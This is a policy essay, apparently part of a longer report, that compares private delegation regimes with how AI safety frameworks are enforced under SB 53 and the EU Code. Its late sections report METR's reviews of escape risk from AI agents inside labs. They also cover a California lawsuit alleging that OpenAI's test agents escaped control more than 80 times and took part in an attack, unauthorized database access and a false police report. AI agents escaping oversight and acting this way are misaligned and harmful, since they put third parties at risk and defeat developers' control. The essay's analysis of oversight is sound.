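But companies could have benefited from the result without aiming for it. Two industry groups opposed SB 53 and Meta refused to sign the EU Code, so the industry had no common plan. Anthropic's first policy also included a promise to pause, which went well beyond anything SB 53 later required. A company that only wanted a mild law would have been unwise to suggest such a strict rule. The explanation is more plausible for companies that published their first frameworks after governments had begun asking for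 them, because regulation was a much clearer prospect by then.

### States taking authority back

Daugirdas describes states as gatekeepers that can let private actors into global governance and later shut them out. In her account, states often reassert their authority after private actors expand their role. For instance, accounting associations from ten countries set up a private board to write financial reporting standards. As more countries gave its standards legal effect, criticism of the board grew, and it was eventually overseen by a monitoring body that states controlled.

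The order of events in AI fits this quite well, from the company frameworks of 2023 to SB 53, the Commission's power to fine providers and the NSA's request. But governments have mostly added duties and penalties to the companies' rules without taking over the thresholds. They had little authority to take back, because no state had set such thresholds before.

A dispute early in 2026 shows that a government may step in to loosen a company's rules. The US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the administration objected to the company's limits on how its AI could be used. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that Anthropic does not get to "make the rules", which are for Congress to make and the president to sign. Although the dispute was about conditions of use, not capability thresholds, a developer that had watched it might hesitate to adopt a safety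 rule the government disliked.

Daugirdas expects states to stay in charge, but other scholars put more weight on the resilience of private authority. Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023), in *The Resilience of Private Authority in Times of Crisis*, emphasize how far private ordering has shaped economic life. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, argue that states and AI companies can strengthen or erode each other, and are not always fighting over a fixed amount of power. SB 53 eroded some of developers' power by exposing them to penalties, but it also strengthened them by giving legal force to thresholds that they choose themselves.

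Green's theory mostly explains how private rules begin, while Daugirdas's account mostly explains what states do once those rules matter. The two have different implications when governments still disagree. Green's theory suggests that entrepreneurial rules will persist, whereas on Daugirdas's account a single government can act alone. California and the EU each passed laws while the major powers remained divided, although neither can enforce its law against a developer that stays out of its market.

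## What older cases of delegation show

Governments have long delegated technical rules and inspections to private bodies, and some of these arrangements have decades of results. Five cases are useful for comparison with frontier AI: accounting standards, the electricity grid, ship inspection, aircraft certification, and a chemical industry program that no state set up. They were chosen for their lessons, not at random, and most are well known partly because of a disaster. They are therefore better evidence of how delegation fails than of how often it fails.

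### Accounting standards in the US and the EU

In the 1930s Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, the power to decide how listed companies draw up their accounts. The SEC has left most of this work to private bodies, and since 1973 to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). American listed companies have to follow FASB's standards, so this is delegated rule-making on a large scale.

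The SEC kept the power to overrule the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) and has used it. In 1977 FASB told oil and gas companies to count the cost of a dry well as an expense at once, instead of spreading it over later years. Smaller explorers objected because their profits would have looked worse. The SEC declined to impose the rule in 1978, and FASB suspended it.

In 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress replaced the voluntary contributions that had partly funded FASB with a compulsory fee on listed companies. As a result, a company that complains about a new standard can no longer withhold funding over it.

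The EU relies on a different private board, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) in London. No state gave the IASB's predecessor its authority when it began, so the EU's arrangement is closer to strong recognition. Since 2005, listed companies in the EU have had to use the board's standards in their group accounts, but each standard applies only after the European Commission endorses it. The Commission can refuse a standard or leave out part of it, as it did in 2004 with some of the rules on financial instruments.

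Both boards have succeeded in producing detailed standards that thousands of companies follow, but they have had the most difficulty when politicians put pressure on them. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies count employee stock options as a cost. Companies lobbied hard against the plan, the Senate condemned it by 88 votes to 9, and FASB settled for disclosure in the notes to the accounts. It did not require companies to record the cost until 2004.

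In October 2008, as the financial crisis pushed down the value of European banks' assets, the EU threatened to make its own exception to the rules of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The board gave way within days and, without its usual public consultation, let banks stop reporting some of those assets at market prices.

The usual reason for letting a state reject private rules is that the private body may be too lenient, but in the stock options and banking cases, politicians wanted a more lenient rule than the experts did. A government with a veto over AI thresholds could likewise use it to get more lenient ones, for example to help its own developers catch up.

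The EU Code of Practice is the AI arrangement closest to accounting standard-setting, since outside experts wrote it and a public authority decided whether it was adequate. But accounting standards make companies measure the same things in the same way so that investors can compare companies, while the Code lets each signatory set its own risk tiers. FASB and the IASB are also permanent bodies that can close loopholes companies find in their rules, whereas the Code's chairs finished their job when they published it.

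### Electricity reliability in North America

Voluntary rules governed the North American grid for almost forty years. Utilities founded the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a large blackout in 1965, and agreed to follow its operating rules. NERC had entrepreneurial authority and could not fine anyone.

On 14 August 2003 several power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the local utility had not trimmed enough. The utility's alarm software had failed, so its operators didn't realize how serious the problem was. The failure spread from one company's network to the next until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. A joint inquiry by the two governments found that the utility had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules, and recommended binding standards with penalties.

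Congress passed such a law in 2005. Under the U.S. Code, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certifies one organization to write and enforce reliability standards, subject to FERC's review. FERC published the criteria for that role in 2006 and certified NERC the same year, according to a later FERC order. NERC had issued its first rules decades earlier, but it wrote most of its current ones after receiving this authority.

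FERC has more control over NERC than any public body has over the authors of AI safety frameworks:

- **Conditions for the job.** Under the U.S. Code, the certified body must be able to impose penalties. It must also give the public notice and a chance to comment, follow due process, and balance the interests of those involved.
- **Approval.** NERC has to file every new or changed standard with FERC. The test in the U.S. Code (2014) is whether a standard is just, reasonable, in the public interest and free of undue discrimination or preference.
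- **Limited deference.** FERC gives due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but the U.S. Code forbids it to defer on how a standard affects competition. This is a sensible distinction, since utilities know more than officials about keeping the lights on but also gain from rules that hurt their rivals.
- **Sending standards back.** A standard takes effect only when FERC approves it. FERC can't rewrite a bad one, but it can return it, and it can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject.

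FERC used this last power after gunmen damaged a substation in California in April 2013. In March 2014 it gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security, and NERC met the deadline. NERC might not have moved so fast on its own, because its members would have to pay for new fences and guards.

The system was much slower to deal with cold weather. After a freeze in 2011 knocked out power plants in Texas and neighboring states, staff at FERC and NERC recommended better protection for the plants, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. In February 2021 a worse freeze cut power to more than 4 million Texas homes and businesses, and over 200 people died. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather standards that August. As the principal, FERC had the authority to order a standard throughout those ten years, so the delay was partly its fault.

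North America has not had another cascading blackout as large as the one in 2003. That is encouraging, though such blackouts were rare under the voluntary rules too.

Like the 2005 law, SB 53 turns a voluntary practice into a duty with penalties. But NERC writes one standard for every company of a given kind and a federal regulator approves it, while under SB 53 each developer writes its own framework and nobody approves it. Utilities also have a stronger reason to want strict rules for one another, because one utility's mistake can black out another's customers within minutes. A reckless AI developer could also hurt its competitors by causing a disaster that turns the public against the whole industry, but in the meantime it may take their business.

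### Ship classification societies

Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and Bureau Veritas, write technical rules for building ships and inspect ships against them. They grew out of marine insurance, because insurers in the coffee houses of eighteenth-century London could not tell whether a hull was rotten. Insurers and cargo owners still expect a ship to have a society's certificate, which gives the societies entrepreneurial authority.

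Classification societies have authority delegated by states. Every ship flies the flag of a state, which must make sure that the ship meets international safety treaties. Many flag states have few inspectors, so they authorize classification societies to inspect ships and issue certificates on their behalf. The state remains responsible under the treaties and can withdraw the authorization. The shipowner chooses a society from those the flag state accepts, and pays it.

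A shipowner who dislikes one classification society's demands can switch to another, or register the ship under another flag. The danger became obvious in December 1999, when the *Erika*, an aging tanker with valid certificates, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts convicted RINA, the Italian society that had inspected the ship, of causing pollution, along with the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total.

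Liability is less certain elsewhere. The tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002. Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the ship, and lost in the US courts in 2012.

After the *Erika* sank, the EU took a larger role in supervising the classification societies that work for its member states. The Commission can now have them inspected, fine them, and withdraw their recognition across the EU. The societies' international association also tightened its rules on transfers, so that an owner can't escape overdue repairs by changing societies.

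Port inspections are perhaps the most useful control, and they don't depend on the flag state. Officials in European ports board foreign ships, detain the dangerous ones, and publish detention records by flag and by classification society. These records contain enough data to reveal a lenient society. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ports inspect 5,000 ships from each of two societies and detain 50 of the strict society's ships (1 percent) and 100 of the lenient one's (2 percent). That gap is roughly four times as large as chance would normally produce.

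California's licensed AI verifiers would closely resemble ship certifiers, because each developer would choose and pay its own verifier. But developers don't have to hire a verifier, whereas a merchant ship can hardly trade without a certificate. AI also has no equivalent of a port, where inspectors can check ships that a certifier has already passed. Since AI catastrophes are too rare to show which verifiers are lenient, a state would need to collect more common signs of trouble, for instance by retesting a sample of the models that each verifier had passed.

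### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner. It has delegated some of the checking for more than fifty years, partly because manufacturers' engineers know their own aircraft best. Under a program the FAA set up in 2005, a unit of the manufacturer's employees, called authorized representatives, can determine on the FAA's behalf that a part or system meets the rules.

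*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of how delegation worked for the 737 MAX. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, so it is partisan in form, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached several of the same conclusions.

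On paper, the FAA kept strong controls. It wrote the safety standards, chose which tasks to delegate, and issued the final certificate. It intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety.

The FAA delegated more and more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks, about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87 percent. The work that the FAA first kept and later handed over included safety documents on MCAS, a new piece of flight control software.

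MCAS could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one of the plane's two angle sensors. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea. A faulty reading also triggered it repeatedly on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board both planes.

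According to the Department of Transportation OIG, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House report helps explain why:

- **Too few engineers.** The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, six of them senior, for about 1,500 authorized representatives. That is more than 60 representatives for each engineer, and the engineers had certification work of their own.
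- **Divided loyalties.** In a Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure".
- **Silence.** Some representatives raised safety concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, because nothing required them to.
- **Weak penalties.** In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of earlier cases, with up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. Its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion.

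More staff would not have solved everything. In two other disputes, over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787, the FAA had technical experts who could judge the work, but its managers overruled them and sided with Boeing.

In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the plane, unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan to move resources from early checks to later audits. They argued that an audit months or years afterwards was unlikely to find an unsafe design, and that a company under financial pressure would not always judge itself correctly.

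The delegation program also has a good record. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers' employees did most of the certification work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that delegation did not cause all of the 737 MAX's problems. Delegation seems to have worked well for familiar technology and badly for a new system that few people outside Boeing understood.

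The FAA has since gone back to something like its original plan. In 2019 it took away Boeing's authority to certify each new 737 MAX as fit to fly, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. Certifying individual planes is a narrower task than approving a design, since it only involves checking that each plane was built correctly. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) describes how Boeing regained this authority. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA found that production quality was similar whichever of them had checked the planes, and it returned the task to Boeing in full in July 2026.

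A principal can test an agent by doing the same job for a while and comparing the results. For the design of the smaller 737 MAX-7, however, Xinhua's *U.S. aviation authority certifies Boeing 737 MAX-7 after nearly decade-long review* (2026) reports that the FAA itself carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other new or critical systems. The review took almost ten years, which gives some idea of how long close supervision can take.

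Boeing's representatives resemble the staff at a frontier developer who test a model and decide whether it has crossed a threshold. In both cases the public relies on employees to report bad news about a product their employer wants to sell. But Boeing's staff applied the FAA's standards, and Boeing could not put a plane into service without the agency's certificate. Frontier developers have less supervision. Under SB 53 and the EU Code, they apply their own thresholds and release models without anyone's approval. The FAA's rule of keeping new and critical work for itself would also be hard to copy, because almost everything about a frontier model is new.

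### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

A leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Canadian chemical companies set up a program called Responsible Care the following year, and the industry's main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely.

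No state delegated the task or kept any control over the codes, though ordinary pollution law still applied. In its early years, the American program had no outside audits and no clear penalties for members that ignored the codes.

A 1986 US law required factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. This made the program easy to evaluate, because researchers could compare members with non-members using data that both had to report.

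In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied emissions from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type. Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

This could just mean that companies with harder problems were more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for that in a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. One possible explanation is that membership protected companies from outside pressure to reduce pollution.

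The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents, which they estimated the program had cut by around two-thirds. Perhaps companies followed the codes when it was in their own interest. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and embarrasses the whole industry, while slow pollution mostly harms other people. In the mid-2000s the American association began requiring outside certification.

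Nuclear operators had more success with a similar idea after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and rate one another's plants. INPO was backed by a regulator that could shut a plant down, and Rees thought this threat was an important source of INPO's influence (*Hostages of Each Other*, 1994).

Responsible Care is most like the Seoul commitments, which also have no outside approval or penalties. Its members at least shared a set of codes, whereas each Seoul signatory writes its own framework. A bigger difference is that no law makes every AI developer publish comparable figures on how dangerous its models are, so nobody can repeat King and Lenox's comparison for AI. The accident result also suggests that a developer's voluntary promise to protect its models from theft deserves more trust than a promise to delay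 a profitable release for the sake of strangers, because the developer has much stronger reasons of its own to prevent theft.

### Who should test AI models

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) drew on nine auditing regimes to work out who should test advanced AI. Their cases include aircraft safety, company accounts, medical software, radio devices, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants and the power grid. For each, they recorded whether public or private bodies developed the audit, collected the evidence and judged it.

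They found that public bodies did more of the auditing where an industry was more "critical", which they define by how much harm it could do to outsiders, how uncertain the risks are, how expensive it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public involvement was also greater in concentrated markets, since a few large companies are easier to inspect than thousands of small ones. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation had high public involvement. At the low end, private auditors test the security of radio devices and the public body only checks the auditors.

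Applying this to AI, they divide the work by how deep the test goes:

| Type of check | Who should mainly do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that need access to a model's inner workings, or that cover national security risks | Public bodies, or experts they appoint | Sensitive information, uncertain risks and expensive checks |
| Tests that only use a model's inputs and outputs | Private evaluators under public oversight | More standardized, and less sensitive |
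| Audits of a developer's governance and security | Private auditors under public oversight | Other industries already have established methods |

A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this, in their rough estimate, along with extensive access to models and facilities.

The study is a useful guide to how states usually divide such work, but it doesn't show which division works best, because Stein and colleagues say they did not measure effectiveness. With nine cases, a pattern could easily come from politics or history. Some of their measures are also crude. For example, they gauge uncertainty partly by the length of international standards, and public concern by the number of Google News results.

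Aviation is also harder to place than their ranking suggests. They describe public bodies as heavily involved at every stage, but according to the House report, Boeing's employees did 87 percent of the certification tasks for the 737 MAX. The FAA was in charge throughout, so both descriptions are defensible, but a government could copy aviation's formal structure and still leave nearly all the testing to developers.

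### What separates the better cases from the worse

Four conditions account for much of the difference between the cases:

| Case | Can the principal judge the work? | Can it reject or amend the rules? | Who pays the private body? | What sanctions exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASB | Yes, the SEC has its own accountants | Yes | Listed companies, through a compulsory fee | The SEC can punish companies and overrule the board |
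| NERC | Yes, FERC has its own engineers | It can reject a standard or order a new one | Electricity users, through compulsory charges | Large fines for utilities |
| Classification societies | Often not, if the flag state is small | Yes, for the inspections it delegates | The shipowner, who chooses the society | Detention of ships; fines and loss of recognition in the EU |
| Boeing's representatives | Only partly, with 24 engineers for 1,500 people | Yes, the FAA writes the rules | Boeing | Small fines before the crashes, loss of some tasks afterwards |
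| Responsible Care | There was no principal | No | Member companies | Very weak at first |

The ability to judge the work probably matters most, because the other powers are of little use without it. The FAA could have refused to certify MCAS as Boeing designed it, but it didn't know enough about the software to see why it should. A state that licenses AI verifiers because it lacks experts of its own is in the same position.

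The power to reject or amend rules is valuable but can also do harm, as the accounting boards found. It is safest when the principal has to apply a published test and give reasons in public, as FERC does. If an official can weaken a rule with a private phone call, developers will want to take advantage of that.

The evidence is strongest on how auditors are paid. Some of it comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Stein and colleagues cite in discussing why auditors' independence matters. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 of these factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements.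 These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment.

Companies or their customers pay for FASB and NERC, and industry money becomes a problem only when the company under inspection can choose its inspector or cut off the funding. A state could charge every frontier developer a fee and assign verifiers itself, which would remove most of a verifier's reason to be lenient.

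Governments seldom take a delegated task away permanently as a sanction. Delimatsis and colleagues argue that private rule-makers tend to keep or even gain power after failures they helped cause. Most of the cases fit this pattern. The accounting boards survived the financial crisis, RINA still inspects ships, and NERC gained new legal powers after the 2003 blackout. Boeing lost part of its role, and the FAA gave that task back only after Boeing showed comparable results. A regulator can realistically impose a penalty of that size even on a company it depends on.

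## Checking whether companies follow the rules

Frontier safety rules can fail at three levels, and each needs a different kind of check:

| Level | What counts as failure | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Published | No framework by the date that the company promised or the law set | A web browser |
| Adequate | A framework that would let serious harm through even if the company followed it exactly | A standard to judge it by |
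| Obeyed | Conduct that the company's own framework rules out | Knowledge of what happens inside the company |

A company can do well at one level and badly at another. A strict framework is easier to break than a lax one, so the company with the best framework may also have the most breaches.

### Who published a framework, and when

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, showed this position for the twenty Seoul signatories in December 2025:

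| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something else (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework yet (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the original sixteen signatories and two of the four that joined later had published a framework for severe risks.

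The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver had published well before then. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published in the first ten days of February. This timing is good evidence that their promise to governments influenced them, because companies that were only following Anthropic's example would have had no reason to publish within days of each other. But xAI had published only a draft by the deadline, and it took six months to release the revised version it had promised within three.

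By December 2025, four of the original signatories (Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) were ten months late in publishing their frameworks, and no government had penalized them. The lapse matters less for Inflection, which had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before the summit and was hardly a frontier developer any more. Mistral has since signed the EU Code, under which companies send their frameworks to the AI Office and the public may see only a summary, so a count of public documents could miss Mistral's framework.

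### How good the frameworks are

In December 2025 Stelling and three colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries and grouped them by whether they concerned identifying risks, analyzing risks, treating risks or governing the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

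Nearly all the companies failed to put a number on the risk they would tolerate, specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or search systematically for risks nobody had thought of yet.

SaferAI promotes stricter risk management, so its choice of criteria is not neutral. Engineers can quantify the risk of a nuclear meltdown because they have decades of data on pumps and valves. Without comparable data, a frontier developer might satisfy the criterion for quantified risk with a made-up number that makes no one safer. The missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, since the Seoul signatories promised to say when they would stop.

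The scores also predate some important changes. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause two months later, which would probably cost it points today.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D-. The institute has campaigned to halt the development of superintelligent AI, which gives it a reason to want bad grades, but outsiders did the grading. These grades are now mainly of historical interest because they came out before SB 53 took effect.

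Even a framework that scores 8 percent doesn't breach SB 53, because the law sets no minimum for a framework's quality. Under the EU Code, the AI Office could at least tell a signatory that its framework falls short.

### How companies scored on their White House promises

The broadest attempt to measure compliance covers the voluntary commitments that companies began making to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen participating companies, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them.

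The companies scored 53 percent on average, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on that promise, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, so their study is better evidence of how openly companies report on their promises than of whether they keep them. A company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it, so the study does not establish that eleven companies left their models unguarded. A company can also publish a good security policy and ignore it.

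It also doesn't compare voluntary promises with legal duties, because all sixteen companies had made the same kind of promise and none faced a penalty for breaking it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has seen more of developers' internal conduct than almost any other outsider. It is not entirely neutral, because it introduced the idea of safety frameworks and depends on developers for access.

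In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It studied the danger that AI agents working inside a developer could escape the developer's control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

METR has also reviewed the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Although METR has no legal power over Anthropic, its review got the company to agree to revise the report. METR then reviewed the report again on the assumption that Anthropic would make the planned changes.

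The August report raised a more serious problem. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its policy calls for extra precautions once the pace of progress doubles. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR used the private figures to calculate the factor implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

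The figure of 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. Anthropic's public answer was more definite than its numbers supported. METR's separate assessment in November found that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

It is less clear whether Anthropic broke its policy. METR was not certain that the July models had crossed the threshold, and it agreed that they posed a low catastrophic risk. Anthropic's November announcement was at worst about three months late. The understatement is a failure of candor and strong evidence that readers should not rely on a developer's public summary of its own test results when the result is close to a threshold.

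Even the company itself can miss some failures. In the same August report, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier meant to block dangerous requests had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then raised its earlier estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". During the eleven months, an outsider comparing Anthropic's published safeguards with its framework would have found nothing wrong.

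### How much the reviewers could tell the public

METR's access to Anthropic grew during 2026, but this did not always let the public see more. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section of the August report using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

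In November METR saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence because it could speed up other developers. The worry is reasonable, since a description of how a lab doubled its pace would help others catch up. But it also gives Anthropic the best reason to withhold the strongest evidence about compliance with this threshold.

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but readers have to trust its account of what is missing. Full disclosure might not have settled the matter, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together.

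### Allegations and lawsuits in California

The main public allegations and official actions since SB 53 took effect are these:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Against whom | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The Midas Project, a watchdog group | OpenAI | SB 53 |
| September | The attorney general, by subpoena | OpenAI | An investigation under state law |
| November | Four nonprofits, by lawsuit | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies | Unfair Competition Law |
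| November | The attorney general, by lawsuit | OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance |

Only the first of these rests on SB 53 itself. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as highly capable at cyberattacks. The Midas Project, which campaigns for AI companies to be more accountable, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI argued that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not.

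The dispute was about what a sentence in OpenAI's document meant. Midas replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Fortune (2026) reports that Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it had announced no penalty by early December.

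One weakness of letting developers write the rules that the state enforces is that a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a company had misread its own words. The company could argue that the text, which nobody had to approve, is vague. It can also clarify the text in its own favor before the next release.

The later actions followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. The attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, but Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) and said it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026).

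California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. The state also claims that agents had already escaped in the weeks before the attack and that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major lab has found.

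Bonta is therefore trying to hold a developer to its own safety promises with a general business law that long predates AI. He seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count more violations, such as one for each customer misled. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct and give up any profits from it.

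If he wins, voluntary frameworks may prove more enforceable than they look, at least where a company has advertised its safeguards. But a win would also give developers a reason to promise less, as SB 53 does.

The four nonprofits had filed a similar suit a few days earlier. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the nonprofits also used the Unfair Competition Law and are asking for court orders rather than money. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs are advocacy groups, and no court has yet ruled on their claims or the state's.

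According to the state's case, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, but an investigation backed by subpoenas obtained a figure about three times as high as the one OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. The investigation did not obtain everything, since the state complains that OpenAI otherwise sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

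### What would show that a legal duty improves compliance

None of this evidence shows whether developers keep legal duties better than voluntary promises. Showing that would require comparing similar companies, some under a legal duty and some not, and no study has done so. The White House scores cover only voluntary promises, and METR's reviews concern a policy that Anthropic calls voluntary. The lawsuits don't provide the comparison either, because officials investigate companies after something has gone wrong. Even a large fine under SB 53 would show only that California enforces the law, not that the law changed what developers do.

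A fair comparison is hard to arrange because SB 53 began to apply to every large developer on the same day, and the developers it leaves out are smaller or foreign and differ in many other ways. Measuring the share of promises that companies keep can also mislead. Suppose a developer has made 200 promises and keeps 140 of them, or 70 percent. When the law takes effect, its lawyers delete 50 of the 60 it wasn't keeping. It now keeps 140 out of 150, or 93 percent, without having changed its behavior. A study would have to use the list of promises as it stood before the law applied, and count any promise the company later deleted as a broken one.

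A better opportunity may come soon if California legislators lower SB 53's computing threshold to cover more models. Evaluators inside the labs could check the same promises for the newly covered models before and after the change: whether the tests were complete, whether the safeguards worked on the day of release, and whether the company delayed a release when its framework required it. They could do the same for models the law already covered, to account for anything else that changed in the meantime.

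The law would have made a difference if developers kept noticeably more of their old promises for the newly covered models, without a similar improvement for other models. The most convincing evidence would be developers keeping commercially costly promises, such as delaying a finished model while a competitor released its own. Evaluators would need the right to publish counts of kept and broken promises, but these would reveal far less than the research data that Anthropic redacted.

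## Legal limits and democratic objections

A safety rule could be unlawful even if every company followed it, if the body that wrote it lacked the legal authority to do so. Courts in the United States and the EU limit how far public authorities may delegate their power to private bodies, and the leading cases in both places arose from disputes in the coal and steel industries.

### Private power over competitors

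The American limit is the private nondelegation doctrine, and its main case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, along with representatives of most miners, set maximum working hours for every mine, including mines whose owners disagreed. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave private businesses power over their competitors.

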